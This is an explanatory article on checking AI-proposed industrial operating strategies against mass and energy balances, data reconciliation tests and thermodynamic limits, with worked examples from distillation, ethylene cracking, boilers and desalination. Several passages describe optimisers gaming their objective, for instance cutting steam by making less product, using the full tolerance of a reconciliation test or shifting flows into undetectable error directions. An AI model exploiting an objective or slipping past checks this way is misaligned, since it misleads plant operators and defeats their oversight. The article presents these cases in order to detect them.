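# First-principles checks on surprising process strategies proposed by AI

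## AI-proposed operating strategies and the problem of judging them

An operating strategy specifies which temperatures, pressures and flows to hold in an existing industrial process, and which pumps, columns or chillers to keep in service. Engineers usually choose these through experience, plant trials and simulation. AI systems now propose strategies too, and at some sites they apply them directly. Some proposals contradict what experienced staff expect, and someone then has to decide whether to try them on a plant where a mistake can spoil product, damage equipment or injure people.

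One way to judge a proposed strategy is a first-principles check, which tests it against physical laws, rate limits or equipment limits without relying on the predictions of the system that proposed it. A strategy that requires more energy to leave a unit than enters it, month after month, will not work, however good the supporting data look. Chemical engineers have long used such checks on each other's designs. Proposals now also come from software that searches many candidates for the best score, and this kind of search finds faults in the score or the model as readily as it finds improvements.

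### How optimisers produce strategies

In a distillation column that separates methanol from water, a reboiler at the bottom drives vapour up the column and a condenser at the top turns it back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product, and the rest runs back down. The reflux ratio is the amount that runs back divided by the amount that leaves. A higher ratio gives purer methanol but uses more steam. A working plant implements a choice like this as a setpoint, the target value that a controller tries to hold. An optimiser is any system that searches for the strategy with the best score. Examples include reinforcement learning, search over a surrogate model and language-model agents, which fail in somewhat different ways.

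In reinforcement learning, software learns a control rule by trial and error. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, set out the vocabulary. The state x describes the process at one moment, for instance by a temperature and a concentration. The control u is whatever the software can change, such as a coolant flow. A policy is a rule that maps each state to a control. Every time step incurs a cost φ, for energy use or for distance from a target, and training looks for the policy with the smallest expected total:

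minimise E( Σ φ(xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁) )

Each control must lie within what the valves and pumps can deliver, and each state must stay inside an allowed region with probability at least 1 − δ. Whatever the plant's owner cares about has to appear in φ or in these limits, because damage that appears in neither adds nothing to the total.

Trial and error on a live plant is slow and dangerous, so much of the training runs in a simulator, and the policy can inherit the simulator's faults. Bloor and colleagues call the mismatch between model and plant a persistent issue. They also draw a distinction that matters for checking. Engineers routinely allow for uncertain numbers inside a model, such as a fluctuating feed, but the usual formulation doesn't address whether the model's equations have the right form.

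Reinforcement learning is worth its added complexity when prices or demand change about as fast as the process responds. When the process settles much faster than they change, engineers can treat each new situation as a separate optimisation problem and solve it quickly with a surrogate model, a fast fitted model that stands in for a slower simulation or for the plant. They run the slow simulation many times, fit the surrogate to the results, and then run a search routine on the surrogate. According to *Reusable surrogate models for distillation columns* (2026), developers train most surrogates for a narrow set of chemical systems and operating conditions. Outside that set, a surrogate is less reliable but still returns results just as quickly and to as many decimal places.

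The newest systems are language-model agents, which read a request in plain English and operate a process simulator through software tools. In *Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, Liang, Groll and Sin (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 to a commercial simulator, AVEVA Process Simulation, and asked it to raise the purity from a 13-stage methanol column from 84.2% (by moles) to above 95%. The agent increased the reflux ratio from 1.0 to 1.5 and got 96.3%. It then tried 1.2 and 1.4, which fell short, and settled on 1.45, which gave 95.1%. Reboiler duty rose by 6.1%. These results should not surprise a chemical engineer, and the simulator computed the purities and duties.

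The same agent also listed possible improvements, including energy savings of 20–40% from heat integration, the use of hot streams to warm cold ones. That figure did not come from a simulation, and Liang and colleagues do not believe it. For the simplest version, in which the hot bottom product preheats the feed, the agent estimated a saving of 15–25%, but Liang and colleagues expect preheating to cut reboiler heat by 2–5%.

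*LLM-guided Chemical Process Optimization with a Multi-Agent Approach* (Zeng, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2025) gave AI more of the job. Its agents, running on OpenAI's o3 model, chose the operating limits for a simulated plant that turns toluene into benzene, then searched within those limits for the best conditions. The agents came within about 2% of the lowest cost found by an exhaustive grid search. They needed 20 to 45 rounds, while the grid search needed 10,000 simulations.

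Both studies used language models from 2025, so their errors are a poor guide to the mistakes current agents make. Work on the approach continues. *CRAFTS* (2026) fine-tunes language-model agents for process simulation. Emerson has added a conversational agent to Aspen HYSYS, another commercial simulator, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software*.

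### Two deployments

Evonik Oxeno, the German chemical company Evonik's business in C4 chemicals (molecules with four carbon atoms), uses surrogates at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Evonik said in November 2026 that its engineers had built a conventional simulation from physical models and measured material data, and validated it against plant records. They then simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models on the results. The company calls these grey-box models because they combine a physical description with fitted parts.

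One application is the distillation of 1-butene, which takes a lot of heat because other molecules in the feed closely resemble it. Operators often run such plants with a safety margin on purity, which uses extra steam. The models search for operating points that meet the specification with a smaller margin. The operator sees the advice on a dashboard and decides whether to follow it, though Evonik is also working on sending results straight to the control system.

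The trade magazine Chemical Processing, citing a paper by Evonik's researchers, reports that daily steam consumption fell by an average of 6% after the dashboard arrived in late 2024, while the product stayed within its limits. Evonik's own article also gives about 6%, but for specific steam consumption, which is steam per unit of product. Specific consumption corrects for output, whereas daily consumption can fall because the plant makes less butene. Both figures compare a period before the dashboard with a period after it, and the feed may have changed in between.

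At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, reinforcement-learning agents from the automation company Yokogawa directly control the acid gas removal unit. In this unit, an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then drives them out so that the solution can be reused. Yokogawa (2025) reports that amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and power use by about 5%. It describes these results as initial, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

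The agents trained in a simulator of the plant before Yokogawa introduced them to the real one in three phases. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the plant's existing safety and interlock functions stayed in place. The article also says the algorithm needs no predefined model. That is true of the learning rule, but the simulator is a model, and a fault in it can affect what the agents learn.

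Evonik reported its own figures, and Fadhili's come from the companies that own the plant and supplied the agents. Neither set looks outlandish, but an outsider cannot tell from a percentage alone what kind of saving it is. Lower amine use is an improvement only if the treated gas stays as clean as before, and Yokogawa's announcement gives no figure for the gas's purity.

### One predicted gain, three explanations

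Suppose an optimiser proposes an unfamiliar combination of reflux, pressure and feed temperature for a column, and predicts 8% less steam. This may be a real discovery, perhaps because staff had run the column with more margin than it needed or had never tried that combination. It may instead be a model artefact, a strategy whose gain exists only because a simulator or fitted model is wrong. For example, a surrogate model with no training data near those settings might overestimate the purity there. Or it may be objective exploitation, where a strategy scores well on the stated objective but fails its purpose. If the objective measures steam per day but not production, the optimiser can save 8% by making roughly 8% less product.

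The predicted saving is 8% in every case. Examining the prediction more closely does not help, because the optimiser picked this strategy for its high predicted saving, and an overestimate raises that figure just as a real saving does. The experts' surprise does not help much either. A strategy can look odd, as some from DeepMind's cooling controllers did, either because it is wrong or because local practice is wrong.

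The optimal reactor temperature in the benzene study may be an artefact, although Zeng and colleagues do not describe it as one. Their simulation fixes the conversion of toluene at 75% whatever the temperature. In the model, a cooler reactor therefore makes just as much benzene per pass and costs less because the feed needs less heating, so the cheapest reactor is the coolest one the limits allow. Both conventional methods in the comparison, the grid search and a gradient-based solver, ended at the lower limit of 827.2 K, and the language-model agents stopped at 830 K. That limit is the average of five guesses by a language model, which ranged from 773 to 873 K.

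In a real reactor of fixed size, the reaction slows as the temperature drops, and below some temperature the conversion falls under 75%. That temperature may be well below 827 K, since Zeng and colleagues cite industrial practice at 773–977 K. Their simulation cannot be used to find it because the model does not include reaction rates.

Saving steam by making less product is a different kind of failure. It is balance-consistent exploitation, meaning objective exploitation that violates no physical law and closes every mass and energy balance. The model may predict the outcome perfectly. To catch this failure, someone has to compare the result with what the plant is for.

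### First-principles checks and their two errors

The checks fall into four families. Mass and energy balances compare what enters a system boundary, an imaginary surface around part of the plant, with what leaves and what builds up inside. Thermodynamic limits, such as the minimum work needed to separate a mixture, apply to any equipment, however well built. Reaction rates and transport limits restrict how much material can react, or how much heat and material can move, in the time and space available. Equipment ratings and operating limits are the pressures, speeds, temperatures and flows beyond which a particular machine fails or no longer works as intended.

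Some of these checks take a minute. The methanol agent calculated the total energy use of the column's condenser and reboiler as 20.6 MJ per hour. The simulator's duties were 10,091 and 10,500 kJ per second, which add up to 20.6 MJ per second, 3,600 times the agent's figure. The agent's figure is equivalent to less than 6 kW, about the power of two electric kettles, which is far too little for a column that boils several kilograms of liquid every second.

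In the benzene study, one agent wrote in its overview of the process that the gas leaves the reactor a few kelvin cooler than it enters. The reaction gives off heat and the reactor exchanges none with its surroundings, so by an energy balance the gas must leave hotter. Zeng and colleagues reproduce the overview as evidence of the agent's technical understanding.

An agent that works through a rigorous simulator still needs other checks. Liang and colleagues describe the simulator as enforcing physical laws and thermodynamic consistency, and so as validating results automatically for novice users. That is largely right for the reflux result but not for the 20–40% saving, which never went through the simulator. A converged simulation also satisfies the laws only under the assumptions someone entered. The trays in the methanol column are assumed to be perfectly efficient, and the conversion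 in the benzene reactor is assumed too. The benzene simulation can therefore close its mass and energy balances at 827 K without any calculation of the reaction rate. This is a good reason to use more than one family of check and to run them outside the model that produced the proposal.

A check either passes or fails a strategy. The strategy itself is sound if, on the real plant, it delivers its claimed gain and serves the purpose behind the objective, and unsound otherwise.

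| | Sound strategy | Unsound strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Passes the check** | Correct pass | Missed fault: a balance-consistent exploitation, or a model artefact that this check cannot detect |
| **Fails the check** | False rejection: the check turns away a real improvement | Correct failure |

A check misses faults when it tests the wrong quantity, draws its boundary too tightly or accepts too much. A false rejection, in which a sound strategy fails a check, seldom means that the physical law is wrong. The more likely cause is an auxiliary assumption, a premise other than the law that the check needs to give an answer. For example, a mass balance needs a complete list of streams. If the list omits a vent line, a sound strategy that sends more gas through the vent will seem to destroy matter.

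An engineer can trade one error for the other by changing the tolerance, which is the largest violation a check accepts. Because instruments drift and measurements scatter, a tolerance of zero would reject nearly every strategy, including good ones. A generous tolerance accepts the good strategies, but also any artefact whose violation is within the tolerance. The weight a pass or failure deserves depends partly on how common sound strategies are among the proposals.

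Operators are much more likely to discover that they accepted an unsound strategy than that they rejected a sound one. An unsound strategy that passes the check goes into operation, where the steam bill or product analysis may eventually reveal the problem. Nobody runs a rejected strategy, so the plant has no record of what a sound one would have saved.

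## Mass and energy balances

For any quantity, over any period, the balance across a system boundary is:

in − out + generated = accumulated

The generated term is negative when a process uses something up. It is zero for total mass and for each chemical element, because chemical reactions rearrange atoms without making or destroying any. Reactions create and consume compounds in fixed ratios. In ammonia synthesis, N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃, the generated terms for N₂, H₂ and NH₃ are −1, −3 and +2 times the amount of reaction. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) treats energy as another "component". Total energy has no generated term, but engineers often count only heat, in which case the heat of reaction appears as a generated term.

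The engineer chooses where to draw the boundary for a balance. If it surrounds the whole plant, a stream that leaves one unit and enters another doesn't appear in the balance. Boundaries around single units show more but need more meters. Where a pipe has no meter, Tamhane and Mah merge the two units it connects, so that the pipe no longer crosses a boundary. In one of their examples, which has ten units, ten metered streams and six unmetered ones, merging reduces the number of balances from ten to five. Four of the units merge with the outside world and drop out of the check, so a strategy that wasted material in one of them would pass.

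### A ceiling on ethylene from ethane

Ethylene is the raw material for polyethylene. Crackers make it by heating ethane until each molecule loses two hydrogen atoms: C₂H₆ → C₂H₄ + H₂. Suppose an optimiser proposes furnace settings that would turn ethane, with no other feed, into 95% ethylene by mass. A mole of ethane weighs 30.07 g and a mole of ethylene 28.05 g. Both molecules contain two carbon atoms, so each ethane molecule can supply the carbon for one ethylene molecule at most. The largest possible yield by mass is therefore

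28.05 / 30.07 = 93.3%

No furnace temperature or catalyst changes this figure, so the claim is false, however well the model behind it fits past data.

A total mass balance would not have revealed this error, so it is worth taking an extra minute to balance each element separately. The 95 kg of ethylene and 5 kg of hydrogen add up to the 100 kg of ethane fed. But the ethane contains 79.89 kg of carbon, and the ethylene would contain 81.35 kg. The products would therefore have 1.46 kg too much carbon and 1.46 kg too little hydrogen, and these errors cancel in the total.

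Real furnaces fall well below the ceiling. According to the Open University's *Introduction to polymers*, the gas after cracking is typically nearly 50% ethylene by mass, with 40% unreacted ethane. The technology site ppPLUS lists 52.8% ethylene and 32.6% ethane at the furnace exit. Both sets of figures are for a boundary around the furnace. Further downstream, a column separates the leftover ethane and returns it to the furnaces, according to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering. If the boundary is around the whole plant and all the unreacted ethane is returned, the ppPLUS figures give an ethylene yield of 52.8 / (100 − 32.6), or 78%. A reported increase from 53% to 78% after a process change may therefore reflect only a different choice of boundary.

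The 95% claim might also be true if it means that 95% of the ethane molecules become ethylene. The yield by mass would then be 88.6%, which the carbon balance allows. Or the plant may have a second source of carbon. Crackers can also run on propane, and 1.8 kg of propane for every 100 kg of ethane would provide enough carbon to raise the maximum to 95 kg of ethylene. A real plant would need far more propane because it operates so far below the maximum. An engineer who left the propane out of the balance would wrongly conclude that the claimed yield was impossible.

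### Balances on a measured plant

A proposal's predicted flows should close every balance to within rounding. A process simulator enforces this. Estimates from a language model, or from a set of surrogate models each fitted to one output, may not close, so the check is useful there, and it is quick. Once somebody tries the strategy on a plant, the evidence comes from meters. Metered flows never close exactly, so the check then requires deciding how large a residual is too large.

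Data reconciliation is the standard way to answer it. The method adjusts the readings until they satisfy the balances, and it tests whether ordinary instrument scatter could explain adjustments of that size. For a plant at steady state, where nothing accumulates, it runs as follows:

1. Put the readings in a vector y and the unknown true flows in a vector x. The matrix Σ describes the expected random errors. Each meter's variance (its standard error squared) goes on the diagonal, and the other entries are zero unless two meters' errors tend to move together.
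2. Write the balances as Ax = 0. Each row of A is one balance, with +1 for a stream that enters, −1 for one that leaves and 0 for the rest.
3. Calculate the residual, r = Ay. If the meters have only random errors, r scatters around zero with covariance AΣAᵀ.
4. Calculate rᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹r. This is the global test. Compare the result with a critical value from the chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each independent balance. A larger result points to a gross error, such as a biased meter or a leak.
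5. If the test passes, adjust the readings to y − ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹r. These are the smallest adjustments that close the balances, once each is weighted by how far the engineer trusts the meter.

For example, a distillation column that splits one feed into a top and a bottom product has one balance, feed − top − bottom = 0, so A = [1 −1 −1].

| Stream | Reading (t/h) | Standard error (t/h) | Reconciled flow (t/h) |
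| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feed | 100.0 | 2 | 98.0 |
| Top product | 64.0 | 1 | 64.5 |
| Bottom product | 31.5 | 2 | 33.5 |

The residual is 100 − 64 − 31.5 = 4.5 tonnes per hour. Its variance is 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, so the statistic is 4.5² / 9 = 2.25. For one balance, the critical value is 3.84, which the statistic would exceed 5% of the time from random errors alone. The readings pass, although 4.5 tonnes per hour are unaccounted for. If the bottom meter had read 28.0 instead, the residual would be 8 and the statistic 7.1, so the readings would fail.

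The tolerance here is 5.9 tonnes per hour, the point at which the test statistic reaches 3.84. An optimiser that searches against the test can use all of that tolerance. Meter drift can also go undetected. If the top meter drifts to read 5.9 tonnes per hour too high, about 9% of the flow, the test misses the fault half the time. The drift has to reach 9.7 tonnes per hour before the test catches it nine times in ten. *Stochastic-Based Accuracy of Data Reconciliation Estimators for Linear Systems*, by Nguyen and Bagajewicz, discusses a definition of instrument accuracy based on the largest bias that would go undetected.

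Reconciliation doesn't correct such a drift either. If the top meter reads 6 tonnes too high and the test still passes, the adjusted top flow is still 5.3 tonnes too high, because the method gives that meter the most weight. The other two flows, which were unbiased, each move 2.7 tonnes away from their true values. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) states that systematic errors carry over into the reconciled values, and that finding them takes redundant measurements.

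The test result also depends on Σ. Doubling all three standard errors lowers the failing statistic from 7.1 to 1.8, which passes comfortably. Bagajewicz writes in *Data Reconciliation and Instrumentation Upgrade. Overview and Challenges* that only a handful of researchers had worked on estimating these variances, and that he knew of no significant use of their methods in practice. Anyone who relies on a passed global test should ask where the standard errors came from.

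Adding balances makes the test much more sensitive. Tamhane and Mah work through a unit with two streams in and two streams out. The readings pass a test on total flow alone, with a statistic of 0.39 against a critical value of 3.84. The streams also contain three chemical components in known proportions, and the readings fail when the three component balances are tested together, with a statistic of 8.455 against a critical value of 7.815. Each component balance passes when tested by itself. The faults appear to be in the second and third readings and nearly cancel within each balance, so only the joint test detects them. Leaving out the second reading lowers the statistic to 0.964, and leaving out the third lowers it to 1.570, both well below the critical value of 5.992 for the two balances that remain.

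Component balances need composition data, which often come from a laboratory rather than from an instrument on the pipe. A panel at an industry show in June 2026 began by asking what AI can contribute when a plant needs lab analyses for its mass balances. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reports that the panellists, who came from companies that sell such software, expected AI to speed up decisions but not to replace first-principles models.

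### Errors that no balance can detect

Some errors get past the global test at any size. Suppose the readings contain a set of systematic errors δ on top of the random errors e, so that y = x + e + δ. Since Ax = 0, the residual is

r = Ay = Ae + Aδ

If Aδ = 0, the systematic errors do not affect the residual, so the test result is the same as it would be with perfect calibration.

With three streams and one balance, such errors are easy to construct. If all three of the column's meters read 10% high, the balance closes as well as before. If the top meter reads 5 tonnes an hour too high and the bottom meter 5 tonnes an hour too low, the residual doesn't change, but the plant seems to have gained 5 tonnes an hour of top product. In general, n measured streams and m independent balances leave n − m independent directions in which errors are undetectable. The column has two such directions and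 only one in which an error can be detected. An optimiser can use the same freedom with real flows, by moving material into whichever stream the objective rewards.

When the test does fail, several different faults can explain the failure equally well. Bagajewicz and Jiang call two sets of gross errors equivalent when they have the same effect in data reconciliation. The difference between two equivalent sets is itself an invisible error. In a six-stream example from Bagajewicz, streams 2, 4 and 5 form a loop, and their meters read 18, 4 and 7. Each row below fully explains those readings, and no test on the balances can show which row is correct.

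| Faulty meters | Stream 2 really carries | Stream 4 really carries | Stream 5 really carries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stream 4 reads 2 too low, stream 5 reads 1 too high | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Stream 2 reads 1 too low, stream 4 reads 3 too low | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| Stream 2 reads 2 too high, stream 5 reads 3 too high | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The flow through streams 4 and 5 could be 4, 6 or 7, so someone checking whether a new strategy had cut the flow around that loop could choose a value that supported the answer they wanted.

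Leaks behave in the same way. In another of Bagajewicz's examples, meters show 100 units entering a vessel and 95 leaving. The difference could be a leak, an inlet meter that reads 5 too high, or an outlet meter that reads 5 too low. The detection method he applies attributes it to the inlet meter, although the example does contain a leak. *Detecting Gross Errors for Steady State Systems* (2009) states that no algorithm can identify gross errors exactly in practice.

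Knowledge from outside the balances can help identify which of two equally suspect readings is wrong. Tamhane and Mah re-examine published data from an ammonia plant that recycles its unreacted gas and purges about 2% of it. The global statistic for the plant's four balances is 15.78, which exceeds the critical value of 9.49. Two hydrogen readings are equally suspect, one on the fresh feed and one on the gas that leaves the separator. Dropping either one lowers the statistic to 0.29, so the balances alone can't show which is wrong. But only the purged 2% of the separator gas counts in the overall hydrogen balance, so the separator reading would have to be wrong by more than its entire value to explain the shortfall. Dropping that reading also makes the reconciled hydrogen flows in five streams negative. A negative flow is impossible, so the feed reading is more likely to be wrong.

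### A diode that emits more power than its supply delivers

A balance can also fail when every meter is right, because a stream is missing from it. Santhanam, Gray and Ram (2012), in *Thermoelectrically Pumped Light-Emitting Diodes Operating above Unity Efficiency*, measured an infrared light-emitting diode that emitted 69 ± 11 picowatts of light while drawing 29.9 ± 0.1 picowatts of electricity, an efficiency of 231%. (A picowatt is a millionth of a millionth of a watt.) A balance with only those two streams leaves 39 picowatts unaccounted for. Scatter is a poor explanation for the gap. If the quoted uncertainties are standard errors, the global test gives 39.1² / 11² = 12.6, far above the threshold of 3.84.

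The explanation is heat. The diode was at 135 °C, and the experimenters applied only 70 microvolts. They give the ratio of light power to electrical power as

η = (ħω / qV) × η_EQE

Here ħω is the energy of one photon, qV is the electrical energy supplied to each electron, and η_EQE is the fraction of electrons that produce a photon that escapes. At the diode's wavelength a photon carries about 0.51 electronvolts, roughly 7,300 times the electrical energy supplied per electron. About 3 electrons in 10,000 produce a photon that escapes. Multiplying the two gives a ratio of light output to electrical input of 2.2, close to the measured 2.31. Heat in the crystal supplies the energy beyond the electrical input. The diode cools very slightly, and more heat flows in from its surroundings. A rule that light out must not exceed electricity in would have rejected a correct result. The same rule applied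 to heat would reject every heat pump, which delivers more heat than the electricity it uses by drawing the rest from air, water or the ground.

The closed balance is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Santhanam and colleagues calculated the heat as light minus electricity instead of measuring it, so the balance had to close. As with Bagajewicz's leaking vessel, a missing stream of 39 picowatts would look the same as a false reading of that size. A false reading was a serious possibility because, even with no voltage applied, the hot diode glowed with about 40 nanowatts in the same range of wavelengths, nearly 600 times the signal. If the voltage slightly changed how well the diode's surface reflected light, the detector would register a change in the glow, which the experimenters might mistake for emission.

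Santhanam, Huang and colleagues tested that explanation in *Room temperature thermo-electric pumping in mid-infrared light-emitting diodes* (2013). They held another diode slightly warmer than the detector and then slightly cooler. A signal caused by reflectivity should reverse sign between the two cases, because the surroundings glow less than the diode in one and more in the other, but the measured signal kept its sign. They also measured efficiencies above 100% at room temperature in two diodes. This experiment, rather than the energy balance, is the good reason to believe that the diodes absorb heat.

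This effect does not make a useful lamp, because it vanishes as the diode gets brighter. The heat that the diode absorbs grows in proportion to the current, while the heat that its resistance generates grows with the square of the current. An energy balance also does not determine how much heat can become light, because it treats all forms of energy as equivalent. *Nonreciprocal Thermophotonic Cooling* (2026), a theoretical study of a related cooling device, derives its upper limit from entropy instead, and the cooling power falls to zero at that limit.

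### Boilers rated above 100%

Condensing boilers also appear to break the energy balance, but the cause is how their efficiency is calculated, not a missing stream. The boiler maker Vaillant gives their efficiency as 105% to 111%. Its customer page first says that a rating above 100% means the system extracts more energy from the fuel than the fuel contains, which would violate conservation of energy. It then correctly explains that the rating leaves out part of the fuel's energy.

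Burning natural gas produces water vapour, which carries heat that it releases only when it condenses. A fuel's higher heating value (gross calorific value) includes that heat, unlike its lower heating value (net calorific value). The Open University's *Energy in buildings* gives a higher value of 53.1 MJ per kilogram for natural gas and a lower value of 47.8. Older boilers sent the vapour up the flue, so the lower value was a fairly good measure of the heat they could use. A condensing boiler has a larger heat exchanger, in which water returning from the radiators at about 50 °C or below cools the flue gas until the vapour condenses.

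Suppose a condensing boiler delivers 50 MJ of heat per kilogram of gas. Its efficiency is 50 / 47.8, or 105%, based on the gas's lower heating value, and 50 / 53.1, or 94%, based on the higher. French and European standards use the lower value, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Efficiency of condensing boilers*. Another technical guide, *Annual degree of utilisation*, calls the higher value physically correct and explains that the industry kept the lower one so that buyers could compare new boilers with conventional ones.

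The check still works once the basis is clear. On the lower heating value, the limit for natural gas is 53.1 / 47.8, or 111%, which makes a claim of 105% credible and rules out 115%. The top of Vaillant's range is at the limit, which would require a boiler with no losses.

Mixing the two bases is the more expensive mistake. Suppose a site has two gas boilers, one rated at 98% on the lower heating value and the other at 92% on the higher. An optimiser that compares these ratings directly will shift load to the first boiler and predict a saving. But the first boiler's efficiency is only 88% on the higher heating value, so the site would burn about 4% more gas for the load that moved. Both ratings are correct, and a reviewer who saw only one of them would find nothing odd.

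A "net" efficiency can mean one that subtracts the plant's own electricity use or one based on the fuel's net calorific value. The Danish Energy Agency's *Technology Data* (2016), a catalogue of power and heating plants that the agency still updates, uses "net" in the first sense. It defines its boundary as the plant and the equipment needed to deliver its energy to the main grid before it gives any efficiencies. A proposal that quotes a net efficiency needs to specify which meaning it uses.

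### Assumptions behind a balance

When a balance on a proposal fails, the engineer should first suspect one of three auxiliary assumptions, and each has its own remedy.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | How to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The list of streams is complete | Propane enters a cracker that supposedly runs on ethane alone | Trace the pipework, including vents and drains, and measure the suspect stream directly |
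| Every figure uses the same basis | One boiler rating uses the lower heating value and the other the higher | Convert all the figures to one basis before comparing them |
| The plant is at steady state, or the accumulation is known | A tank fills or empties during the trial | Read levels and temperatures at the start and the end |

Steady state is the assumption that real plants satisfy least well. Bagajewicz concedes that processes are never truly steady and describes the usual complaint that averaging the readings mixes real changes in the plant with instrument noise. For linear balances on units that store nothing, he cites proofs that the reconciled results are the same if engineers handle the data properly. Where units do store material, he says the deviations can be small. He is less reassuring about nonlinear balances. Energy balances are often nonlinear because engineers calculate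 a stream's heat by multiplying its flow by a temperature change, and both carry errors. So a small residual in an energy balance during a changeover is less trustworthy than the same residual in a mass balance.

Storage can explain a residual only for a while. In the column example, the failing readings left 8 tonnes an hour unaccounted for. That liquid might be collecting in the bottom of the column, but if the bottom is 3 metres across and the liquid weighs 750 kg per cubic metre, the level would rise by 1.5 metres every hour. Any level gauge would show the rise, and the column would flood before the end of a shift. Because storage is limited, it affects the residual less in a longer trial. If 8 tonnes go into storage in one hour, they add 8 tonnes per hour to that hour's residual, but only a third of a tonne per hour to the average over a day.

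## Thermodynamic limits

A strategy can satisfy every mass and energy balance and still be impossible. A kilowatt of heat is the same in an energy balance at any temperature, so the balance closes even for a heat exchanger in which lukewarm water boils a hotter stream. This exchanger cannot work because heat does not flow from cold to hot unless something drives it.

Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy can be generated but never destroyed. Friction, mixing and heat flow across a temperature gap all generate it. Heat Q that crosses a boundary at absolute temperature T carries entropy Q/T with it, and streams of material carry entropy too. An entropy balance has the same form as a mass or energy balance, except that the generated term can't be negative. If a proposal's entropy balance closes only with a negative generated term, the proposal is impossible.

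Engineers often prefer to work with exergy, which has units of energy. The exergy of a stream is the most work it could produce while coming to the temperature, pressure and composition of its surroundings. The exergy of heat Q supplied at temperature T is Q(1 − T₀/T), where T₀ is the temperature of the surroundings. If the surroundings are at 25 °C, a kilowatt-hour of heat can yield at most 0.30 kWh of work at 150 °C and 0.11 kWh at 60 °C.

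Lienhard (2018), in *Entropy Generation Minimization for Energy-Efficient Desalination*, combines the energy and entropy balances of a desalination plant. When the streams enter and leave at the temperature and pressure of the surroundings, the result is:

work supplied = least work + T₀ × entropy generated

The minimum work a process requires depends only on the streams that enter and leave it, not on the equipment between them. An engineer can therefore calculate it to check a proposed strategy even if nobody understands how the strategy works.

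### The least work to desalinate seawater

An optimiser might propose new pressures and flows for a desalination plant that turns half of its seawater into fresh water. It might predict that the separation will take 0.9 kWh per cubic metre of fresh water. The plant uses reverse osmosis, in which pumps force seawater against a membrane that lets water through and holds back salt. Without this pressure, fresh water would flow through the membrane towards the salt. The osmotic pressure Π is the pressure that just stops this flow, so pushing a small volume dV of water out of the seawater takes at least Π dV of work.

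As fresh water leaves, the remaining brine gets saltier and Π rises. If Π is proportional to the salt concentration and starts at Π₀, it reaches Π₀/(1 − r) once a fraction r of the seawater has become fresh water. Adding up the work and dividing by the fresh water produced gives:

least work per unit volume = (Π₀/r) × ln(1/(1 − r))

Typical seawater holds about 35 grams of salt per litre and has an osmotic pressure of about 28 bar, or 0.78 kWh per cubic metre. At 50% recovery (r = 0.5), the formula gives 1.08 kWh. *The Future of Seawater Desalination* (Elimelech and Phillip, 2011) gives 1.06 kWh, and *On the potential of forward osmosis to energetically outperform reverse osmosis desalination* (McGovern and Lienhard, 2014) gives 1.05. The prediction of 0.9 kWh fails because it is about 15% below these figures, which differ from each other by only about 3%.

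Before rejecting the strategy, an engineer should confirm the salinity and recovery used to calculate the 1.06 kWh minimum. Elimelech and Phillip give 25 grams per litre as typical of water from the Tampa Bay estuary, and at that salinity the minimum is only about 0.76 kWh. For ordinary seawater at 25% recovery, the formula gives 0.90 kWh, so the prediction would be right at the limit.

Lower recovery is usually a poor way to save energy because the plant has to take in and clean more seawater for each cubic metre of product. Elimelech and Phillip put the energy for intake, pretreatment, post-treatment and brine discharge at more than 1 kWh per cubic metre. If most of that grows with the intake, halving the recovery adds as much as 1 kWh per cubic metre but saves only about 0.5 kWh in an ideal single membrane stage. An optimiser that scores only the membrane stage would still select the lower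 recovery.

Another stream may supply some of the work. Treated wastewater is much less salty than the sea, so a plant can use it to dilute the seawater through a membrane before desalination. McGovern and Lienhard point out that this takes less energy than desalinating undiluted seawater but more than purifying the wastewater directly. Heat is another possible source, and Elimelech and Phillip describe a process that could run on waste heat below 60 °C and use little electricity. A claim of 0.5 kWh of electricity per cubic metre could then be true, but the other 0.56 kWh of work would have to come from at least 5.3 kWh of heat at 60 °C. A proposal that leaves this heat out of its system boundary will seem to violate the second law.

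### Floors that belong to a design

Real desalination plants use much more than the minimum work, partly because of how engineers arrange them. The figures below are from Elimelech and Phillip and are for ordinary seawater, at 50% recovery where the figure depends on the plant's design.

| Arrangement | Energy per cubic metre of fresh water |
| --- | --- |
| Any process, with no entropy generated | 1.06 kWh |
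| Two membrane stages with ideal equipment | 1.28 kWh |
| One membrane stage with ideal equipment | 1.56 kWh |
| Well-designed real membrane stage | about 2 kWh |
| Whole plant | 3–4 kWh |

A single stage needs 1.56 kWh because the pump must apply the same pressure to the whole membrane. The brine at the outlet has an osmotic pressure of about 56 bar, so the pump must supply at least that, although the seawater at the inlet needs only half as much. The excess pressure near the inlet generates entropy. With two stages, the plant can treat the less salty water at a lower pressure and raise only the remaining brine to 56 bar.

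Suppose an optimiser proposes 1.4 kWh for the membrane step. A reviewer who remembered 1.56 kWh as "the thermodynamic minimum" would reject it, and would be right if the plant had a single stage and the strategy changed only the setpoints. But if the plant can run its membranes as two stages, 1.4 kWh is above the two-stage minimum, though still ambitious for real pumps.

The minimum energy for a given design is often a more useful check than the thermodynamic minimum for any design. Elimelech and Phillip use it to assess ultra-permeable membranes, whose supporters expected large energy savings. Existing plants ran at pressures only 10–20% above the osmotic pressure of the brine. Even a perfectly permeable membrane could remove only that excess, which would cut the energy for a single stage by 9–17%. Changing how the process is arranged could save more. Purdue University's *Batch design cuts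 excess energy consumption in reverse osmosis desalination by 82%* summarises a 2024 study of 39 plants. The study's modelling suggests that state-of-the-art methods could eliminate 69% of the energy used above the thermodynamic minimum, and that future technologies such as batch operation could eliminate 82%.

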